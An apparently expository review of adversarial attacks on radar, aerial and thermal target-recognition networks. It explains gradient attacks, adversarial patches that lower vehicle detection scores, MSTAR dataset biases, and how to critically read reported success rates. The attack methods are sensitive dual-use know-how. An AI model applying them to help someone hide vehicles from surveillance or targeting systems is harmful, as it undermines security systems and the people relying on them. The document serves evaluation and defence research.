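# Adversarial attacks on radar, overhead-imagery and infrared target recognition: what has been demonstrated and how far it carries to the field

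## Target recognition in radar, overhead and thermal images

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and name vehicles, aircraft, ships or people in sensor images. Satellites and drones produce more imagery than analysts can look through, so armed forces want software to screen it first. Civil agencies use much the same methods for traffic surveys, port monitoring and disaster relief. Over the past decade, deep neural networks have largely displaced older methods. A network learns from labelled images which patterns go with which object, without anyone specifying the patterns in advance.

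Researchers discovered more than a decade ago that they could often find a small change to an image, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, that made a network trained this way give a wrong answer with high confidence. An adversarial attack is a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the sensor, chosen by optimisation to cause errors in a recogniser, which is any model that finds or names targets in an image. Researchers have published attacks on radar, overhead and thermal recognisers. How far each result applies to a system in service depends on which model the experimenters attacked, which images they used, and whether they physically built the attack or only computed it.

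### How each sensor makes its image

In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving aircraft or satellite illuminates the ground with microwave pulses and records the echoes from a long series of positions. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the reflector, and the change in its phase from one position to the next gives the reflector's place along the flight path. Software then combines the echoes coherently (in phase), as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAIPAS*. Returns from the same point on the ground reinforce each other, producing an image as sharp as one from a far longer antenna than the aircraft could carry.

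A radar image looks little like a photograph. Corners and flat plates give the strongest echoes, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where no pulse arrived. The ground around both produces a grainy return, which radar engineers call clutter. The cluster depends heavily on the aspect angle, the direction from which the sensor views the target. This angle is given by azimuth (the bearing around the target) and incidence (the angle from the vertical). If the vehicle turns a little, some points fade and others brighten. People interpret such images poorly, and Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the operator therefore probably depends on software and the attacker has little need to make a change look innocent.

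An overhead camera on a drone, aircraft or satellite records reflected light, normally sunlight, so its images change with the sun's position, shadow, haze and season. The detail available to the recogniser depends on the ground sample distance, which is the width on the ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 m long spans 45 pixels at 10 cm per pixel and 15 pixels at 30 cm.

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, most of which the scene emits itself. A surface emits more when it is hotter or has a higher emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature. It also reflects infrared radiation from its surroundings, so a polished metal plate under a clear sky can look colder than it is. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) note in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that radar and infrared sensors work at night,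 unlike visible-light cameras, but that radar gives away its own position because it transmits.

The physics of each sensor also determines what an attacker has to change. Ink alters reflected light but barely affects a radar echo, which depends on shape and on the material's electrical properties. It affects a thermal image only if it changes temperature or emissivity. A successful attack on one type of sensor is therefore weak evidence that another is vulnerable.

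### What a recogniser outputs

A classifier takes a small image, usually cropped around a single object, scores each class on its list, and returns the class with the highest score. Unless its designers have added a rule for rejecting doubtful cases, it has to choose from that list, so a classifier trained on ten vehicles will give one of those ten names to an eleventh vehicle or to an empty field.

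A detector searches a whole scene and returns a bounding box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds (Wang, Yao and colleagues, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, 2022). YOLOv3, a 2018 detector used in many overhead experiments, divides the image into grids at three scales, and each grid cell proposes three boxes. Each box has an objectness score from 0 to 1, which is the model's confidence that the box contains an object. The operator sets a threshold score for keeping a box. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) set theirs at 0.5 in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, then discarded duplicate boxes that overlapped too much.

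A successful attack on a classifier makes it mislabel a target, while an attack on a detector can make it miss the target entirely. If every box over a car scores below the detection threshold, the car does not appear in the output, and an analyst who works from that output has no reason to check the image for it.

### Adversarial attacks and the attacker's knowledge

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, give the usual formal statement for a classifier:

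$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ is normally the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The constraint caps the change to any pixel at $\epsilon$. In one of their comparisons $\epsilon$ was 16/255, so no pixel could change by more than 16 of the 255 steps between black and white.

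An attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, the quantity that training lowers by adjusting the parameters. The standard procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. It then changes all the pixels by one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats.

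Other attacks keep this scheme but change the constraint. An adversarial patch is a printed or thermal pattern confined to a limited area, within which pixels may change by any amount. Du and colleagues optimised theirs to lower the detector's highest objectness score, with penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In the radar attack of Lemeire and colleagues, the optimiser adjusts the positions and orientations of a few metal reflectors rather than individual pixels.

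These attacks require a gradient or a substitute for one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and so can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters. The two main options are then to send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs, or to train a surrogate model, optimise against that, and rely on transfer, meaning that the same change also works on the attacked model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates white-box from black-box attacks in its taxonomy and treats transferability as a separate topic.

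Du and colleagues chose the white-box setting because it is the worst case for the defender, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe it as an upper bound on vulnerability. That is fair for this kind of patch against this detector, but a different kind of attack could do more.

An attack can be called "black-box" even when the attacker has the target model's training data. Peng and colleagues object that in most radar studies the surrogate learns from the same measured images as the target, which an adversary facing a guarded military system would not have. When they trained surrogates on synthetic radar images instead, the best average success rate against eleven target models fell from about 80% to about 40%, though they then narrowed the gap by improving the surrogate. The attacker did not know the target's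 parameters in either case, and most of the difference came from sharing its training data.

### Three grades of evidence

Published attacks also differ in how far anyone went towards carrying them out, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

A digital attack edits the image file after the sensor produces it. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes added to every image. Of two widely used networks, ResNet50 misclassified 72% of the altered radar images, against 2% of the originals, while VGG16 misclassified only 14% of the altered images. To use such an attack in the field, an attacker would need write access to the data between the sensor and the recogniser, and could then do cruder things, such as deleting the image. Du and colleagues therefore see the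 main use of digital attacks as producing examples to train more robust models.

A simulated physical attack allows only changes that objects in the scene could cause, but it is tested only in simulation. Lemeire and colleagues took real radar images of military vehicles, calculated the echo that four corner reflectors would produce, and added the resulting reflector image to the real one. (A corner reflector is three plates at right angles that return a strong echo towards its source.) The white-box version caused AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, to misclassify 69.1% of the images it had recognised correctly, a share known as the fooling rate. The simulation was more realistic than earlier work because the attacker did not know the direction from which the radar would look.

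Papers often call such attacks "physical" without qualification. Lemeire and colleagues use the term, though they state that nobody had yet physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. Ruan and colleagues prefer "pseudo-physical" for attacks that follow the physics of scattering but still alter the finished image. In the title of a radar paper, "physical" usually means that the optimiser was held to physical constraints, not that the attack was physically tested.

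In a field demonstration, real objects carry the attack and a real sensor images them outdoors. Du and colleagues printed patches on coated paper, fixed them to the roofs of three cars or laid them in strips around the cars, and filmed from about 40 m up in a building and from a drone at 60 m. The objectness score ratio, which is mean objectness with the patch divided by mean objectness without it, ranged from 0.20 to 0.75 depending on the car, the lighting and the type of patch. They tested a white-box attack on one detector at two sites, using patches they had optimised on images of those sites.

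Their experiment also shows why the grades should be kept separate. When they pasted the patterns into images of the street, strips around a car cut objectness by 81% on average and a roof patch cut it by 71%. In the physical test on the street, with a white car parked in the sun, the strips cut objectness by only 25% and the roof patch by 71%. Wang and colleagues list common reasons why attacks weaken outside digital tests, including printer colour error, camera noise, shadow, rotation and bending of the material. Because of these effects, a ranking of attacks from digital tests may not hold in the field.

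Woo and Lee published new digital tests of these patch layouts in 2026, with a similar outcome, but the paper adds no second field test. Their table of field results repeats the 2021 values, and their frame counts of 5,225 and 2,126 are the totals of the footage that Du and colleagues shot.

### MSTAR and its limits

Most attack studies on radar use the MSTAR dataset (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which came from a 1990s programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its public part covers ten vehicle types: the armoured vehicles BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70, the tanks T-62 and T-72, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. An airborne X-band radar (wavelength about 3 cm) imaged them at a resolution of about 0.3 m.

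The images come from four incidence angles, 75°, 73°, 60° and 45°. Many papers give these as depression angles, measured down from the horizontal, of 15°, 17°, 30° and 45°. Only three of the ten types have images at 60° and 45° incidence. At 75° and 73°, each type has roughly 200 to 300 images, or one every degree or two of azimuth around the full circle.

In the standard test, a classifier trains on the images taken at a 17° depression angle and then identifies the targets in those taken at 15°. Deep networks now score about 99%, but that score has several faults as a measure of battlefield accuracy. The best documented fault involves the grass around the targets.

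Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods could score well on MSTAR by exploiting background clutter that training and test images share. All the images of each vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a T-72 has the same ground around it in both sets. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much networks rely on this clutter. It divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter and calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average change in the correct class's score when that region is added, taken over all combinations of the other regions. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total. The most accurate network, at 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, which contributed 50% compared with 27% from the vehicle. Networks can use clutter to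 identify vehicles partly because the contrast between vehicle and ground differs from type to type but stays the same between training and test.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the check with a modern network and extended it to a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025, *ATRNet-STAR*) built the dataset to replace MSTAR. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and the vehicles are not neatly centred. Shaya trained and tested separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on that square alone.

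| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Shaya blanked out the vehicle in MSTAR images, leaving only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network on the blanked images. The network still identified the vehicle nearly three times out of four. This shows that the ground is enough to identify the vehicle, but does not by itself show that a network given the whole image relies on the ground. The evidence for that is the region-by-region measurement by Li and colleagues.

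The bottom row is the one most relevant to field use. A network that scored 96.8% on held-out images from its two training scenes scored 22.8% on images from three other scenes. Blanking out the background recovered only 8 percentage points, so misleading clutter explains a small part of the fall. Some of the rest probably comes from buildings and trees that block the vehicle's echo or overlap it, and some from a training set a quarter the size of the test set. The 22.8% is not an estimate of a military system's accuracy, since the task was to separate 40 vehicle types, many of them similar cars, after training on sparse scenes. MSTAR can't be used to measure this kind of effect because, as Liu and colleagues point out, most of its public images come from a single location.

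Accuracy also falls as the viewing angle moves away from those in the training images. The standard MSTAR test changes the depression angle by only two degrees. On ATRNet-STAR, with the amount of training data held fixed, Shaya found mean accuracies of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Gaps in the reference images also produce confident-looking mistakes. When a network had training images at the test angle for 30 target types, but none closer than 45° for the other ten, it labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30.

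Liu and colleagues found that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR. Attack researchers have a practical reason to keep using it, because an attack meant to work from any direction needs images of one scene from every direction. Lemeire and colleagues considered other datasets but rejected them because they lacked such images. ATRNet-STAR samples azimuth only every 5° in its city scene and every 30° elsewhere.

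The faults in the MSTAR dataset also affect the results of attacks tested on it. If a classifier takes a third or a half of its evidence from the grass, an attacker who puts bright reflectors there may be disturbing a cue that a recogniser trained on varied ground would never have learned. Such a recogniser could be harder to fool than the MSTAR figures suggest. It could also be easier to fool, because when a model is already unsure on new ground, a smaller disturbance can change its answer. Tests on MSTAR alone cannot show which is the case.

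## How to read a reported success rate

A reader would have to work out what a success rate measures even if the dataset were better than MSTAR. Two teams can run the same test and publish figures tens of points apart because they divided by different totals, or because one counted missed vehicles while the other averaged scores. The examples marked "invented" use made-up numbers to show the arithmetic.

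### Fooling rate

The fooling rate is the usual measure for a classifier. Lemeire and colleagues define it as

$$F=\frac{\text{images classified correctly without the attack but wrongly with it}}{\text{images classified correctly without the attack}}$$

Suppose that a classifier recognises 180 of 200 images and an attack flips 90 of those 180 answers. The fooling rate is 90/180, or 50%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, provided the classifier still gets the other 20 images wrong. Some papers use another denominator. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020), for example, defines its fooling rate over all attacked inputs. By that definition, the fooling rate in the same test is 110/200, or 55%, because it includes the 20 images that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack.

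The gap widens when the classifier is weak. If it recognises only 40 of the 200 images and the attack flips 20 of them, the first definition still gives 50% and the second gives 90%. Accuracy, meanwhile, drops by only 10 points. Shaya's radar network was nearly this weak on new scenes, so a fooling rate measured there would cover less than a quarter of the images.

The fooling rate also weights all errors equally. Calling a T-72 tank a T-62 counts as much as calling it a bulldozer, though the first error would matter less to most commanders. Lemeire and colleagues average the rates for each vehicle type, so their 69.1% does not show whether the attack worked poorly on some types.

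### Average precision loss

For detectors, many papers report the loss of average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but usually lets in more false boxes. If $p(r)$ is the highest precision the detector reaches at recall $r$ or above, then

$$\mathrm{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,\qquad \text{AP loss}=\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{AP}_{\text{attacked}}$$

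Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. For a detector that looks only for cars, the two are the same.

The size of the loss depends on the starting score. In Woo and Lee's test, one roof patch cut mAP from 56.2% on clean images to 6.0%. That is a loss of 50 percentage points, or 89% of the starting value, and papers report losses both ways. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, started at 100% because they treated the detector's own output on clean images as correct. Their figures therefore leave out any person the detector missed in the clean images.

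Average precision (AP) combines missed targets and false alarms in one number, and it does not depend on the operator's score threshold. In an invented example, a detector gives each of ten cars a score of 0.8 and makes no false detections, so AP is 100%. If a patch adds ten false boxes scoring 0.9, AP falls to 50%, although the detector still finds every car. If a different patch lowers every car's score to 0.3 and adds no false boxes, AP stays at 100%, but an operator using a threshold of 0.5 sees no cars.

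### Measures based on the objectness score

Du and colleagues proposed three measures that follow the detector's score for each car. For digital tests they use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), which compares the same image with and without the patch:

$$\mathrm{AORR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{E_j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{E_j}\frac{s_{j\ell}-\tilde s_{j\ell}}{s_{j\ell}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $E_j$ the number of cars detected in clean image $j$, $s_{j\ell}$ a car's clean score and $\tilde s_{j\ell}$ its score with the patch. Both Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee print $E_j$ in front of the two sums, where it has no definite value. The formula above averages within each image first. The other possible reading pools all the cars, and the results can differ a lot. In an invented example, one image has a single car whose score falls by 80%, and another has nine cars whose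 scores each fall by 20%. The first reading gives an average fall of 50% and the second gives 26%.

AORR covers only cars that scored at least 0.5 before the attack, and it does not show how many fell below that threshold afterwards. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is a 33% reduction but leaves the car detected, while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 is only an 18% reduction but means the detector misses the car.

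Woo and Lee treat AORR as their main measure because the optimiser works directly on objectness. They also report mAP and call the two consistent. Both measures do show large effects, but they disagree about which patches are better. Woo and Lee optimised each patch layout with and without simulated weather:

| Patch layout | mAP, no weather | mAP, weather | AORR, no weather | AORR, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
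| On the roof | 6.0% | 4.1% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| Strips around the car | 7.5% | 4.9% | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Strips on two sides | 10.9% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 66.5% |

A stronger attack produces a lower mAP and a higher AORR. Simulated weather made every patch worse by AORR, as Woo and Lee conclude, but better by mAP. The mAP differences are too small to be good evidence that the weather step helps, but the conclusion that it hurts depends on the choice of measure. *ARMOR* (2026), which describes a defence for aerial detectors, reports mean confidence with its standard deviation and adds AP where false alarms matter.

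In a field test nobody can film the same instant with and without the patch. Du and colleagues therefore compare two recordings, one with the patch and one without it, using the objectness score ratio (OSR) and the normalised detection rate (NDR):

$$\mathrm{OSR}=\frac{\bar s_{\text{patch}}}{\bar s_{\text{clean}}},\qquad \mathrm{NDR}_\tau=\frac{d_{\text{patch}}(\tau)}{d_{\text{clean}}(\tau)}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the car's mean score over all frames of a recording, and $d(\tau)$ is the share of those frames in which its score reaches the threshold $\tau$. Lower values mean a stronger attack. Any other difference between the recordings, such as light or camera position, also affects both ratios.

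An OSR means little without the clean score and the detection threshold. If a hypothetical car has a clean score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, an OSR of 0.75 lowers the score to 0.675, and the detector still finds the car. An OSR of 0.5 lowers it to 0.45, and the detector misses the car. The detector starts to miss the car when the OSR falls below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. This assumes that every frame has the mean score. A mean of 0.45 could also come from a car that scores 0.9 in half the frames and 0 in the rest, which the detector would find half the time.

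NDR does count detections, but because it is a ratio, it doesn't show the detection rate before the attack. An NDR of 0.5 could mean that detections fell from 100% of frames to 50%, or from 20% to 10%. NDR also depends on the threshold, which is why Du and colleagues plot it over a range of thresholds.

### Why the control is a random pattern

A sheet of paper on a car roof covers part of the car and changes its colour, whatever is printed on it. To measure what the optimisation added, experimenters have to repeat the test with a random pattern of the same size and material in the same place, then compare the two results. Several random patterns are better than one, since a single pattern may happen to work unusually well or badly.

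A defender also needs to know whether random patterns work as well as the optimised one. If they do, the recogniser has trouble with partly covered targets, and an ordinary tarpaulin might defeat it. If only the optimised pattern works, the attack exploits something more specific in the model, and another model may not share the weakness.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, showed the value of such baselines in a controlled indoor test. They tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2, an earlier version of the detector used in many overhead tests, with three optimised patches and a plain white square of paper. They varied distance, patch position and lighting, and scored each patch by the average fall in detection rate compared with no patch. The optimised patches scored 0.54, 0.42 and 0.14, and the white square scored 0.24. The third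 patch did worse than plain paper, but without that comparison it would have looked like a weak but working attack.

In their no-patch baseline, the detector missed the vase in all 500 frames when it was at its closest position under LED light, so a miss with a patch in that position is not evidence of a successful attack.

Bagley and colleagues found a practical way to run controls for person detectors. They put a screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure and displayed each pattern on it, including random noise and plain black, so that nothing else moved between tests. Lemeire and colleagues ran a control in simulation, where randomly placed reflectors had a fooling rate of 7.4%. Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but report no outdoor tests of them, so their field results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof.

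### A thousand frames of one car

A drone filming at 25 frames a second collects 1,000 images of a car in 40 seconds. Consecutive frames share the same car, patch, light and background, so they mostly repeat the same result and amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent observations.

Suppose each of $n$ frames gives a result with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two frames have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean has one contribution from each frame and one from each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs:

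$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent observations would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 frames and an illustrative within-car correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1,000/900.1, or about 1.1, so the video carries about as much information as one independent observation. Filming for longer would hardly help, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. A confidence interval that treated the frames as independent would be 30 times too narrow.

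Even much weaker correlation makes a success rate less precise. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, which addresses the same problem in medicine, shows that a correlation of 0.01 among 1,000 observations makes the standard error 3.3 times larger. The effective sample size is then 91.

The formula assumes that all pairs of frames are equally correlated. Frames far apart in time or taken from different directions are less correlated, so a long flight around a car provides more information than a hover above it. The formula also applies only to conclusions about cars in general, though a thousand frames can show quite precisely what happened to one car on one afternoon.

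Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's results show how strong the correlation between frames can be. They took 500 frames for each of 80 combinations of patch, position, lighting and distance. In 53 combinations, the number of vase detections was either 500 or zero.

Papers on video recognition increasingly allow for this with a cluster bootstrap. It repeatedly draws whole videos at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time, and takes the spread of those results as the uncertainty. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, treats its 71 test videos as the sample size, and *RAVEN-Bench* (2026) resamples 100 pairs of visible and infrared aerial videos. Neither paper concerns attacks, but the method would apply to them directly.

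But the method needs more than a few vehicles. Du and colleagues recorded 7,351 frames, but only three cars carried patches. In their car park the OSR was 0.21 for the blue car, 0.51 for the grey one and 0.75 for the white one. The blue car was in shade and the others were in sun, so its lower OSR could be due to the car, the light or both. With so few vehicles, separate results for each are more informative than an average with a narrow error bar. MSTAR has a similar limit, with one scene per vehicle type.

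### Missed frames and lost tracks

A satellite may take one image of a site and not return for hours, so a single missed detection can be enough for the attacker. A single miss matters less in drone video because software usually links detections from successive frames into a track and maintains it through short gaps.

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated that an attack on a driving system would have to cause 60 misses in a row to erase an object under a commonly recommended setting. That setting keeps a track for two seconds after the last detection, which is 60 frames at 30 frames a second. If each frame were independent, an attack that succeeded in 90% of frames would succeed in all 60 frames of a given run only 0.2% of the time ($0.9^{60}$), and one that succeeded in 98% would do so 30% of the time.

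Frames are not independent, however, and here the correlation helps the attacker because missed detections come in long runs. As an invented example, suppose two patches each hide a car in half of the 600 frames of a 20-second video. The first works in every other frame, and the tracker never loses the car. The second works for ten seconds without a break, so a tracker that drops a target after two seconds without a detection loses the car for about eight. The detection rate is the same for both patches, so a paper on video also has to report how long the gaps in detection last.

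Tracking is not a dependable defence against an attacker who plans for it. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that pulls the track away from the real object by shifting the detected box. In simulation on driving video, it succeeded nearly every time when the attacker controlled three consecutive frames, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time.

Tests on commercial cars suggest that a model's failure rate under attack can differ greatly from that of the system containing it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers think a major reason is that the cars keep a detected sign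 in memory until they have driven past it, so an attack must work for as long as the sign could be detected. Published rates can also be too low. One attack whose original paper reported a success rate under 20% succeeded every time against one car's sign recognition. Road signs are very different from military targets, and fielded target recognisers may have no such memory, but an assessor needs to find out whether they do.

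### The best patch, angle or vehicle

Reporting only the best of several results overstates the success rate, even when every measurement is unbiased. As an invented example, suppose ten patches each have a true success rate of 40%, and each test has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten results will average about 55%. The extra 15 points are luck and would probably disappear if the winning patch were tested again.

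An attacker can legitimately search for the best patch, but its success should then be measured on data not used in the search. Bagley and colleagues picked their two patches from a sweep over dozens of settings, then reported APs of 22% and 16%, compared with 25% for an earlier design. Part of that advantage may come from the search. Lemeire and colleagues reached 69.1% after comparing four optimisation algorithms, which scored from 35% to 64%, and then tuning the best one. Those gaps are probably too large to be luck, but a test on images not used to make these choices would settle the question.

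Choosing the best angle is harder to defend, because the attacker normally doesn't control where the sensor will be. The strongest patch in Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's test removed every detection in some conditions and none in others, so a paper that showed only the favourable conditions could have reported 100%. Phrases such as "up to" are a warning that a figure is a best case. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), for example, reports AP drops of up to 87.86%, which is more than an attacker should expect.

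Poor results may also go unreported. Bagley and colleagues tested their patches physically against models they had not optimised on, and state that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Readers would usually never learn that such a test had taken place, so the published record probably overstates how often attacks work, though nobody can tell by how much.

### Questions for any paper

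The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Did the experimenters edit image files, simulate objects in the scene, or place real objects in front of a real sensor?
2. What did the attacker know about the model, and did the attacker have its training data?
3. How well did the recogniser perform without the attack, under the same conditions?
4. What counted as a success, at what threshold, and out of which images?
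5. How well did a random pattern of the same size do in the same place?
6. How many different vehicles, sites and days does the result cover, however many frames there were?
7. Who chose the patch, vehicle and viewing angles, did they choose before or after seeing the results, and what happened with the rest?
8. Does the fielded system act on single images, or does it combine several looks before it reports or drops a target?

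## Attacks that change the pixels of a radar image

Attacks that edit the finished image remain the most common kind in research on radar recognisers. In the survey by Ruan and colleagues, they far outnumber attacks that model objects in the scene. Studying them requires only a public dataset and a trained network.

### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image once:

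$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

It moves every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. As an invented example, take a classifier for images of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It computes the score

$$s=2x_1-x_2+3x_3-2x_4-1.2$$

and answers "tank" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. A tank image with pixels (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.4, so the answer is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack darkens the two pixels with positive weights and brightens the two with negative weights. With $\epsilon=0.1$ the image becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5), the score drops to −0.4 and the answer changes to "truck".

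The score fell by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × 8. An MSTAR image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 such contributions, all pushing the score the same way, so a change too faint to notice can alter the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. If all the weights were equally large, the attack would move the score 128 times as far as typical random changes of $\pm\epsilon$.

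Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big[x^{(t)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With $\eta=0.04$, the tank's score falls to 0.08 after one step and −0.24 after two. The third step would bring the total change in each pixel to 0.12, so the projection limits it to 0.1 and the score ends at −0.4. The one-step attack gives the same score because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same direction for every image. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, and recalculating it at each step usually produces a stronger attack within the same limit.

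### White-box results on MSTAR

Early studies found large effects. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier*, applied the one-step attack to a graph neural network, which processes an image as a set of linked points. With pixel changes below 3/255, the attack cut accuracy on the 2,425 images of the standard MSTAR test from 99.09% to 11.79%, which implies a fooling rate of at least 88%.

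Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, attacked an MSTAR classifier on 500 images, 50 of each vehicle type. Its accuracy without a defence was:

| Limit on pixel change | One step (FGSM) | Iterated (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.001 | 57.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.002 | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

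The paper does not give the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in the common 8-bit format, and saving the image in that format would round away most of the attack.

This classifier was also unusually fragile. Brignac and colleagues added random noise to 100 copies of each clean image and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 99.5% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, but 28.9% at 0.01 and 20.0% at 0.02. The collapse under attack at 0.002 therefore came from optimisation, since random noise of similar size did no harm. But a network that fails under slightly heavier random noise would probably also lose accuracy with a change of sensor, and its accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how a better-built network would perform. Light noise also raised accuracy well above the 90% measured without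 it, which is odd and leaves the baseline in some doubt.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, obtained much lower success rates than Ye and colleagues, even with larger pixel changes. They ran eight existing white-box attacks on eight MSTAR networks, and the average fooling rates ranged from 70% to 74%. They do not state $\epsilon$, but the noise level they report for the one-step attack corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 7/255, more than twice that of Ye and colleagues.

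Differences between networks may explain some of this, but the iterated attack also looks undertuned. It did worse than the one-step attack on three of the eight networks, which should rarely happen when both have the same limit and the attacker knows the model. The 70% to 74% range probably understates how vulnerable these networks are.

### One pattern for many images

FGSM and PGD compute a new change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint pattern could make a network misclassify most ordinary photographs. The attacker looks for one $\delta$ such that

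$$f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for most images } x,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

A common method is to adjust a single pattern to raise the average loss over one batch of images, then keep adjusting it on the next batch. The attacker can do this in advance and then add the pattern to images never seen before.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, tested this on eight MSTAR networks, using a pattern they had optimised on simulated radar images. With a limit of 16/255, the average fooling rate was 64.6% on 1,000 images that all eight networks had recognised. They also tested random noise, drawn uniformly between the positive and negative limits:

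| Network | Random noise, 16/255 | Universal pattern, 16/255 | Random noise, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 0% | 45.3% | 2.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2% | 48.7% | 6.3% |
| ResNet50 | 2.6% | 69.2% | 18.8% |
| VGG11 | 6.4% | 53.0% | 27.2% |
| AlexNet | 24.5% | 67.4% | 52.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9% | 81.2% | 85.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9% | 77.4% | 89.3% |
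| Average | 26.7% | 64.6% | 45.8% |

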